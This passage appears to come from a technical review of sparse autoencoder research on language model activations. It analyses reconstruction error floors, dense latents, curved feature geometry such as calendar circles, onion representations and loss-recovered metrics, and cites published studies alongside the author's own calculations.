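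A fitted floor does not prove that there is variance no SAE can explain, because a slow enough decline in error looks like a constant. With an exponent of 0.04, a thousand times as many latents would reduce the error by only 24 percent. Rate-distortion theory implies that on isotropic Gaussian data, the exponent can be at most 2k/d in the long run, where k is the number of active latents and d is the number of dimensions. This limit is 0.08 in the experiment above and 0.04 for 50 active latents in 2,304 dimensions.

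Undertraining can also flatten the curve. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analyses 844 public SAEs from Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and notes that the largest SAEs in the collection are the furthest from convergence.

### Unexplained as a share of what?

Published error figures use different denominators, so they often can't be compared directly.

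- Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one and divide the squared error by the error from guessing the mean. Long activations therefore count no more than short ones.
- *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. An error that is the same on every input doesn't count.
- Zaher and colleagues divide each squared error by the squared length of that activation, without subtracting the mean. They then average over the middle 90 percent of tokens.
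- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports the error outside the first principal component.

The average squared length of an activation is its total variance plus the squared length of the mean activation. If these two terms are equal, dividing the squared error by the average squared length instead of the variance turns an FVU of 0.30 into about 0.15. A dominant principal component lowers the unexplained fraction more. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs left 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component.

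Some "unexplained" figures don't describe activation variance. Shi and colleagues list one that measures the share of influence passing through error terms in a diagram of the model's computation, and another based on how many prompts researchers felt they could explain.

Recent figures for unexplained variance still vary widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 latents on image captions and photographs. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that turn observations of the Earth's surface into vectors.

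| Source | Activations | Active latents | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massive Activations* | Several models, outside the first component | 64 | 12–33% |
| *Representation Alignment* | Gemma 3 1B, captions | 32 / 128 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| *Representation Alignment* | Gemma 3 4B, captions | 32 / 128 | 0.28 / 0.22 |
| *Representation Alignment* | DINOv2-large, photographs | 32 / 128 | 0.40 / 0.32 |
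| *Earth Embeddings* | AlphaEarth | 16 | 2.7% |
| *Earth Embeddings* | Tessera | 16 | 8.4% |

*Representation Alignment* treats its residuals as small enough to justify assuming sparsity, but Gaussian vectors with unequal variances can also give errors of this size, as calculated earlier. The Earth embeddings have a better comparison, since SAEs with frozen random directions were also tested on them. These left 22 percent of the variance unexplained on AlphaEarth and 47 percent on Tessera, and learning the directions removed most of that error.

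### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of the residual a linear function of the activation can predict. They used 329 public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens, dropped the first 200 positions of each, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

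The first regression predicted the squared length of the residual. Its R², the share of variance it explains, was between 0.70 and 0.95. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers. The second regression predicted the residual vector itself, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. This R² was lower for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0.

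Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the residual "linear error" and the rest "non-linear error". As SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, linear error in the middle layers shrank, while non-linear error stayed at roughly the same share of the variance. In other layers, non-linear error also fell somewhat. Wide and narrow SAEs did worst on the same tokens.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at width n followed 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317). The constant term, 0.186, was above the non-linear error, so the extrapolation implies that some linear error would remain at any width.

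They ran several experiments to find out whether the two parts really differ:

- *Training new SAEs on each part.* They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, whose linear and non-linear errors were about equal in size. A new SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of 0.54, and one trained on the non-linear error reached 0.59. Automated descriptions also worked about 5 percentage points better for the latents from the linear error.
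- *Putting each part back.* They ran the language model with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts. Each part repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the non-linear error is not harmless noise.
- *Improving the encoder.* They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a good code that uses the same decoder and the same number of active latents. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the non-linear part hardly changed.
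- *Using other SAEs.* Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the non-linear error.

The loss experiment shows that both parts affect the network's loss, but the evidence that they differ in kind is weaker. The new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained in both cases, and a gap of 0.05 is small by comparison.

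### Three sources in one residual

Engels and colleagues explain these results with a model that adds a dense component to the sparse sum:

x = a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ + Dense(x)

The dense component could be Gaussian noise, non-linear features or anything else that a few directions can't capture. The residual then has three sources: the dense component, features the SAE hasn't learned, and errors the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned. Linear error seems to come mostly from the first two, and non-linear error mostly from the third.

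To check this, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sparse sums of known directions. They hid some latents to imitate unlearned features and added noise to the activations or to the reconstructions. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions.

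The same check failed when Engels and colleagues built activations from random vectors. They used 100,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and left some out to imitate an incomplete SAE. They added no noise, so there should have been no non-linear error. But the variance explained by the partial sum plus the linear prediction followed a parabola and was lowest when an intermediate number of vectors was missing. They suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real feature directions.

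The parabola follows from a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the missing features account for a fraction D of the variance in every direction and are independent of the other features. The best linear prediction of the missing part is D·x, because a linear map can't separate the missing features from the others when both occupy the same space. This prediction leaves D(1 − D) of the total variance unexplained, which is 25 percent when D is one half. So ordinary missing features can produce non-linear error when features overlap heavily, even without a dense component or any mistake by the SAE.

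### The same pattern without features

Error can be linearly predictable without features, too. In a well-trained SAE, the residual is almost uncorrelated with the reconstruction, since otherwise adjusting the decoder would reduce the error. A linear function of x can therefore predict at least a fraction of the residual's total variance roughly equal to the FVU, whatever the data. If the FVU is 0.3, the R² is at least about 0.3. Engels and colleagues instead average R² over coordinates, a difference that Shi and colleagues point out.

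The guaranteed R² is a minimum, and unequal variances raise R² above it. The table applies the split to the earlier Gaussian example, with 2,304 dimensions, 50 active latents, 5 bits per coefficient and a variance proportional to 1/n for the nth component. It assumes the best possible code.

| Latents | Total FVU | Linear part | Non-linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 65,536 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
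| 1,048,576 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

In the Gaussian example, the linear part of the error shrinks as the number of latents grows while the non-linear part stays constant, as in the middle layers of Gemma. The R² for predicting the residual falls from 0.72 to 0.66. The example also reproduces the result of a check by Engels and colleagues, who found that SAE reconstructions were about 10 percent too short and asked whether the linear error merely corrects this. They concluded that it doesn't, because the linear error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. In the example, the similarity is between 0.52 and 0.55.

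This doesn't mean Gemma's activations are Gaussian. Trained SAEs don't reach the best possible code, and their non-linear error is larger than 6 percent of the variance. But the constant non-linear error is not, on its own, evidence of non-linear features or a faulty encoder. A fair control would be to train SAEs of several widths on covariance-matched Gaussian vectors and split their residuals the same way.

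### Does a predictable length indicate a sparse sum?

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the squared length of the activation itself from a linear function of x. The prediction was almost perfect, which they described as reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis.

The paper's argument first assumes that features are perpendicular and that each feature i is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. If a is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, then the inner product a·x adds up sᵢ² over the active features, which equals ‖x‖². This linear prediction of ‖x‖² is less accurate if strengths vary. If they follow independent Poisson distributions with mean 1, the paper's formula gives a correlation of 6/√44 = 0.90 between the predicted and actual values (the paper prints 0.73).

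A dense Gaussian with a non-zero mean can also pass this test. The following is a calculation, not a published result. Let x = μ + g, where μ is the mean and g is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. Then

‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·g + ‖g‖²

The middle term is a linear function of x. The last term is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, because g and −g are equally likely. The best linear prediction therefore has

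R² = 2μᵀΣμ / (2μᵀΣμ + tr Σ²)

If all directions have equal variance, R² is 2r/(2r + 1), where r is the squared length of the mean divided by the total variance. This gives 0.67 at r = 1 and 0.91 at r = 5, although the data contain no features. With unequal variances, a smaller mean can produce the same R². For example, if the variance of the nth principal component is proportional to 1/n in 2,304 dimensions and the mean lies along the first component, R² is 0.91 at r = 1.

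Sparse sums can also fail the test. Suppose 65,536 equally common features have random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and an average of 50 are active at once, each with strength 1. A similar calculation gives an R² of only about 0.04. R² is low because no single vector a can have nearly the same inner product with so many overlapping directions.

A high score may therefore come from a large mean or a few dominant directions. Subtracting the mean first would reduce the Gaussian's score to zero, but sparse sums with heavy superposition would still fail the test. Engels and colleagues also found that the length of the non-linear error was harder to predict than that of the linear error. They took this as a sign that the non-linear error contains fewer unlearned features, but these counterexamples make that weak evidence.

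### Latents that are active all the time

Some dense signals end up in the reconstruction instead of the residual. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these latents are training artifacts, they removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of less active latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

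Most dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for positive and one for negative values along the same line. An SAE could represent the leading principal components of Gaussian data in the same way. The pairs and the retraining experiment therefore show that the dense directions are a property of the activations, but not that they are meaningful.

Other experiments suggest that many of them do. Some dense latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, in the last layer, lay in a subspace with little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Removing some of these changed how uncertain the model was about the next word. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the step that rescales activations fixed, so the network probably uses these directions to adjust its confidence.

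Another group of dense latents seemed to follow the current topic. One pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed activations along these latents' directions and asked a language model which of the two topics the continuation matched. The answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases for the best pairs when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

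These dense directions still add to the activation, so they are compatible with additivity, but they violate sparsity. The topic latents also seem to lack a fixed meaning. An SAE can represent a few such directions because only one latent in each pair is active on a given input. A dense signal spread over hundreds of directions would use up an L0 of 50 (50 active latents per input), so most of it would be left in the residual.

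### Adding a dense part to the dictionary

One response is to give the dense part its own coefficients:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ + c₁u₁ + … + c_q u_q

The u's are a small number q of directions whose coefficients may be non-zero on every input. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense channel of this kind to SAEs, citing work by Tasissa and colleagues on learning dictionaries for mixed sparse and dense signals.

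In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, routing the dominant direction around the SAE reduced the error outside that direction by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1 to 5 percent in the other models. A single dense direction can therefore account for a substantial share of an SAE's error in other directions, but in most of these models it accounts for little.

Adding dense directions would reduce the error on any data, and with q = d the error would be zero. A fair comparison should therefore keep the number of coefficients fixed, for example by comparing an SAE with 50 active latents to one with 30 active latents and 20 dense directions. The covariance-matched Gaussian is again a useful control, since dense directions should help there too. The results support the dense model only if its sparse part also fits real activations much better than it fits the Gaussian.

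### Four explanations and how to separate them

The residual could contain rare features, encoder errors, a dense signal, or curved features (properties that trace a curve or surface instead of a straight line). Each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rare features | Training on more text about a topic reduces the error on new texts about it, and the new latents correspond to rare, strong signals |
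| Poor encoder | A better search for codes reduces the non-linear error with the same dictionary and L0 |
| Dense signal | The residual looks Gaussian on new data, even along directions chosen for their heavy tails |
| Curved features | The error varies smoothly as a concept changes, and a small non-linear decoder for that concept removes it |

Rare features account for at least some of the residual. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) continued training a Gemma-2b SAE with 16,384 latents on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related web text. The language model predicted the text of physics papers better with this SAE's reconstructions than with those of an SAE trained further on general web text. Its latents also promoted more of the rare physics words. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the split into linear and non-linear error to SAEs trained on clinical text.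 Their residuals were smaller than those of Gemma Scope, and a larger share was non-linear. The paper concludes that specialised SAEs learn the missing linear features and leave the non-linear part. But a smaller error also lowers the guaranteed R², so part of this shift could occur without any change in the kind of error.

*The encoder* seems to matter less, judging by the gradient pursuit experiment, but that experiment kept a dictionary trained for a one-pass encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the dictionary and a matching pursuit encoder together on images of handwritten digits. With 10 active latents, one-pass SAEs stopped improving as the dictionary grew, while the matching pursuit SAE kept improving, so the encoder can cause an error floor. A lower error still wouldn't prove that the SAE had found the right features, since matching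 pursuit reconstructed the data well in *SynthSAEBench* but recovered the planted features poorly.

*A dense signal* has no comparable direct test. It is plausible because SAEs improve slowly on Gaussian noise, and the dense latents show that some signals are active almost all the time. But thousands of unlearned sparse features would also look almost Gaussian along most directions, so the test in the table needs directions chosen on separate data.

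Zaher and colleagues favour curvature as the explanation. They could estimate floors at only six layers of the Gemma models. Within each model, layers with higher estimated curvature and more local dimensions had higher floors. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, where curvature was the main predictor of the error at the largest SAE size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, but these were easy because they had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active latents.

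The curvature estimate could also count a dense signal as curvature. It measures how much variance lies outside the leading local directions, first among an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and then among its 200 nearest, and treats the increase as curvature. But differences from the activation can span at most 30 dimensions with 30 neighbours and up to 200 with 200, so a flat cloud with hundreds of dimensions would also show an increase. Measuring the covariance-matched Gaussian in the same way would show how much of the estimated curvature is real.

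## Structure that independent sparse directions do not predict

In trained networks, related features often have similar directions, and some are arranged in a recognisable order, such as calendar order. If features only had to be kept apart, any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work, and the direction for Monday would be no closer to the one for Tuesday than to the one for cheese. The structure could mean that a feature needs more than one dimension, or only that one-dimensional features tend to occur together.

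### Days of the week on a circle

A plane in activation space could hold one two-dimensional feature or two ordinary ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish these cases with a definition. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

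- *The parts are independent.* A feature for places would be reducible if it consisted of latitude and longitude and neither helped to predict the other.
- *The feature is a mixture.* On some inputs b is zero and only a can vary, and these inputs form a separate group from the rest. Dog breeds that each have their own direction and never occur together are an example.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes. One index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible plane scores high on the first index and low on the second.

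To find candidates, they sorted the SAE latents for a layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups with similar decoder directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and computed both indices for each group. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In the right plane, the days and months lay on circles in calendar order, and Mistral 7B had similar circles.

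Under the strict definition, seven exact points on a circle always form a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. The case for a two-dimensional feature is therefore stronger if activations also fill the gaps between days. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah suggests checking whether midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. But a strong Tuesday feature plus a weak Wednesday feature would also produce a point between the two days, so this doesn't rule out one-dimensional features.

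They also tested whether networks use the circles. Their prompts asked, for example, which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 day questions and 125 month questions correctly. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month, moved an activation to the point for a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. When they moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

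The plane from the SAE's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. GPT-2 also had the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions, so a circle alone is not evidence that a network can do calendar arithmetic.

These results contradict one-dimensionality but leave additivity and sparsity intact. Engels and colleagues propose a revised model:

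x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f is now a short vector instead of a single number, and each matrix V maps its f into a low-dimensional subspace. Few features are active at once, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other.

### Curves that bend

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) develop this idea for features with a continuous range of values, such as hues or dates. They assume that each value has its own direction and that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between directions depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. Together, the directions form a manifold, which is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. They prove that distances along the manifold are proportional to distances between the values. Years that are ten apart should be ten times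 as far apart along the curve as consecutive years, however much the curve twists.

In GPT-2, the order of the years along the curve matched their true order with a rank correlation above 0.99. Colour names and dates formed loops in OpenAI's text embeddings. Neither these loops nor Mistral's day and month circles were flat. Mistral's circles weave up and down in a third dimension that a two-dimensional plot hides.

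Bending may help the network compute, because the next layer reads activations largely through linear maps. A linear map can read the value z from a simple arc. If the curve also bends along separate directions for z² and z³, a linear map can read any cubic polynomial in z. Discarding the smaller principal components as noise could therefore remove information that the network uses. The model of Modell and colleagues still adds up a few features, so it also drops only the assumption that each feature is one-dimensional.

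### How a circle looks to an SAE

Suppose a feature can take any value on a circle, and n latents have directions spaced evenly around it. With one active latent, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest direction. If the angle between the point and that direction is θ, the relative squared error is sin²θ. The worst point lies halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n from each, so its relative squared error is sin²(π/n).

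| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error | Average squared error | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| 12 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.87 |
| 31 | 1.0% | 0.34% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.998 |

With 31 latents, exactly one is active on each point (L0 is 1), and each is active on about 3 percent of the points. The reconstruction is nearly perfect, and people could probably describe each latent, for instance as a narrow range of hues. One curved feature therefore looks like 31 sparse ones. Surfaces need many more latents. Keeping the worst error at 1 percent with one active latent takes at least about 400 latents on an ordinary sphere and more than half a million on a sphere in six dimensions.

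Instead of tiling the circle this way, an SAE can reproduce every point on it exactly with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, with at most two active at a time. An ℓ1 penalty still slightly favours tiling, because the sum of the coefficients averages 1.27 with four latents and approaches 1 as the number of latents grows. This is consistent with the small gains on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

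*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* raises the concern that tiling manifolds could use up latents needed for rarer features. Suppose the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents finds is proportional to only N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many latents.

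It is unclear whether this happens in practice. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause this problem. But when the artificial features also varied in strength, adding latents to the SAEs stopped helping after about two per dimension. The varying case is probably more realistic, since the calendar circles in GPT-2 also vary in strength and look more like cones.

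Estimates of α conflict. In Gemma Scope, latent frequencies fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. The paper gives α as 0.5 to 0.7 on this basis, but its formula for the slope, −(1 + α), would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. The same formula would give an α between 0 and 0.2 for the steeper slopes of −1.00 to −1.20 in the work on progressive coding. Neither estimate is reliable, because latents may not correspond one to one to features.

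Fine tiling should also produce latents with nearly parallel neighbours. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE that the researchers inspected, those neighbours never activated, so the pairs were not tiling a manifold. This check would miss coarser tiling. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports an intermediate pattern in real SAEs, which it calls dilution, where each latent covers a broad part of a manifold and these parts overlap. On a temperature manifold, for example, one latent covers cold weather and another covers extreme heat.

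### Magnitude instead of direction

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present a more serious challenge in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

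The smallest networks stored the order of the tokens in the sizes of their contributions. In a simplified version, the memory after reading b, d, a might be

x = 1·e_b + 0.1·e_d + 0.01·e_a

where each e is a token's direction. The largest term determines the first output, b. The network feeds b back in as input, subtracts its term, and can then read d. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

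To test this, they tried to change one token in memory so that the network would repeat the edited sequence. Two methods assumed that each position, or each pair of neighbouring positions, had its own linear subspace. The third added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of successful edits.

| Memory size | One position per subspace | Pairs per subspace | Onion |
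|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also worked in the largest networks, where linear subspaces worked at least as well, so its success alone does not identify the representation. The case for onions in the smallest networks also depends on the linear edits failing there. Decoders built to read the whole sequence at once from a 64-dimensional memory, including a non-linear one, also failed, while decoders that removed one token at a time succeeded.

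This contradicts the rule that intensity acts as scaling. Multiplying a token's term by ten moves the token to an earlier position instead of making it more strongly present. No direction represents "d is in second place", because d has the same direction in every position.

Yet the simplified memory is still a weighted sum of token directions, so a dictionary of 30 such directions would reconstruct it exactly, with at most nine active. An SAE could therefore fit well even if each latent indicated only that its token occurs somewhere in the sequence. If token d were in both second and third place, its coefficient would be 0.11. A small residual can also be important, since an SAE that kept only the largest term would leave just 1 percent of the energy unexplained but miss every token after the first.

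The result refutes the claim that neural networks use only linear representations, but its scope is limited. Onion representations suit a memory that a network reads in a fixed order. They were the only solution that appeared in networks with 64 dimensions or fewer, where giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models face similar pressure to compress, but they didn't test transformers.

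### SAE designs as assumptions about shape

Features that differ in magnitude are also a problem for SAE encoders. The flat boundary of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can cut an arc from a circle, but it can't isolate a cluster near the origin if other clusters surround it farther out.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for detecting an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one. In a second experiment, five clusters each occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

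They then designed an SAE for such data, called SpaDE. It measures an activation's distance from each of a set of learned points and converts the distances into weights that are zero for most points and add up to one. Its best latents had an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. Its best latents also did equally well on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

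However, weights that sum to one describe where an activation lies among known points, so they aren't a natural way to describe several independent features added together. The test concepts were also mutually exclusive, which suits SpaDE. The experiments therefore show that a mismatch in shape can make an SAE fail, but not that language model activations consist of clusters.

### Features that occur together

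A circle of directions can also arise when every feature is one-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used a list of zeros and ones to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. They trained an autoencoder to compress these lists into at most 1,000 dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. Each word had one direction, and the compressed vector was exactly the sum of the directions of the words present.

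The months formed a circle. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the first two principal components of the raw month data already show the same circle. A linear readout recovered 98 percent of the months' variance, although no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

Overlap helps here because related words provide evidence for each other. When "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" makes the autoencoder more likely to recover "Christmas". The autoencoder recovered "Beatles" poorly from that word alone, but in context it recovered the word in 81 percent of the test samples that contained it. A negative bias and the ReLU prevented the autoencoder from wrongly recovering "Beatles" when only related words appeared.

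Sharing directions also takes smaller weights than keeping every word separate, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours it. The overlap shrinks with more dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the compressed vector, the months became almost perpendicular, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer.

This experiment contradicts independence and the requirement that directions barely overlap. Additivity and one-dimensionality hold by construction, so a circle alone does not refute either.

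Geometry can also come from what a network computes. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative position of pairs of US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not explain any structure. The network learned a map, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22 percent when they removed those directions.

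The researchers call such coordinates value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which only detect whether something is there. Both explanations could apply to the days of the week. The experiments on Llama and Mistral suggest these models use the angle as a value, while GPT-2's circles might reflect little more than which words occur together.

### Dependence over time

Features also depend on what came earlier in a text. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally, at different positions in a text. This dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed almost constant in artificial data with stable statistics. This suggests that later activations need more features, which would explain why SAEs reconstruct the first tokens more easily. The correlation between activations a given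 distance apart also changed with position.

The previous 500 activations can reportedly explain up to 80 percent of an activation's variance. This is limited evidence of dependence, because 500 vectors span a large space. By a rough calculation, 500 unrelated Gaussian vectors in 2,304 dimensions would explain about 70 percent of the variance of another such vector if the variance of the nth component were proportional to 1/n. The changing correlations are better evidence of dependence.

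Lubana and colleagues then built an alternative to the SAE called Temporal Feature Analysis. It predicts part of each activation's code from earlier activations, without limiting how many latents can be active, and codes the rest sparsely. The predicted part plays a similar role to the dense component in the model of SAE residuals.

On web text, the new method and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79 percent of the variance, so reconstruction gives no reason to prefer either. But the new method's predicted codes were similar for tokens from the same event in a story, whereas the SAE's codes mostly grouped tokens by word. The predicted codes had an advantage here because they came from the context.

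These results contradict the implicit assumption in SAE training that features are independent across positions and equally numerous at each. The sparse linear model requires neither. It would be in doubt only if the number of active features grew until it was no longer small compared with d.

A fixed L0 can cause an SAE's set of active latents to change where nothing in the network changes suddenly. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE reconstructs a manifold well with no more active latents than the manifold has dimensions, some neighbouring points must have different sets of active latents.

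### Is the geometry part of superposition?

Jake Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that an explanation based on superposition is incomplete even if SAEs work perfectly. Suppose someone receives an exact description of every feature and when it is active, then assigns the features random, nearly perpendicular directions. The resulting activations would contain the same features, but the days of the week would no longer lie on a circle, and a network that relied on their order could not use them. Giving that person the true decoder matrix would solve the problem, but Mendel does not count the matrix as an explanation because nobody understands what it contains.

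On the opposing view, directions can form groups while the sum remains sparse. Olah describes a manifold as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, each with a fixed meaning and its own ray from the origin. Shi and colleagues use Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires only that directions overlap and that a decoder can recover the features, so overlap can be meaningful. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs between features that share a subspace because they are related.

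The disagreement is partly about what the hypothesis includes. One commenter on Mendel's post objected that adding all the correlations between directions would concede Mendel's point, since they determine the whole arrangement apart from a rotation. Another proposed a narrower version, in which only the total interference on a feature matters, not which features cause it. The ordered circles contradict that version but are consistent with the equation for x, which allows any arrangement of directions. They also conflict with the extra requirement of small overlap, since neighbours among seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Treating the week as one two-dimensional feature removes this conflict.

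The revised model may therefore be enough for reconstructing activations or counting active features, but Mendel is right that a list of separate features leaves out the structure needed to explain how a network does calendar arithmetic.

It's also unclear how much of a network has such clear geometry. In a comment on Mendel's post, a researcher who co-wrote the paper on calendar circles said the team had looked at about 2,000 groups of latents from Mistral, and only the days and the months were clearly interesting. The team looked for recognisable shapes in two-dimensional plots, so they could have missed features with more dimensions or less familiar structure.

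## Whether the network treats modelled activations as its own

Researchers can also replace a real activation with a modelled one built from SAE latents, run the remaining layers and see whether they respond as usual. This is a predictive check that measures discrepancy by the network's response, so it can reveal which errors matter to the computation. However, later layers may respond as usual even when the activation is inaccurate, and an unfamiliar activation may change their response for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

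One measure of the response is the increase in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the original probability of each possible next token and Q is its probability after the replacement. KL divergence can detect changes that the loss misses, such as when the most probable token changes from "dog" to "cat" while the correct token keeps a probability of 10 percent.

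### Loss recovered

SAE papers often convert the loss into a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this definition:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them (zero-ablation). A perfect SAE scores 100 percent, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0 percent.

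Zero-ablation can destroy most of what the network has computed, so the denominator is often large and high scores are easy to get. The score also depends on how much zero-ablation raises the loss. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 scores 97.5 percent where zero-ablation raises it by 8, but 90 percent where zero-ablation raises it by 2.

Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2 percent for their SAE with 16 million latents. They consider it more natural to measure the computing power needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted.

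*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE reconstructions raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 2.97 to 3.20, slightly above the 3.19 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. Using the SAE thus raised the loss about as much as switching to a model one fifth the size. Yet if zero-ablation left the model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8, and the SAE would still score 97 percent on loss recovered.

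Researchers still use loss recovered, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging them.

### Texts longer than the training texts

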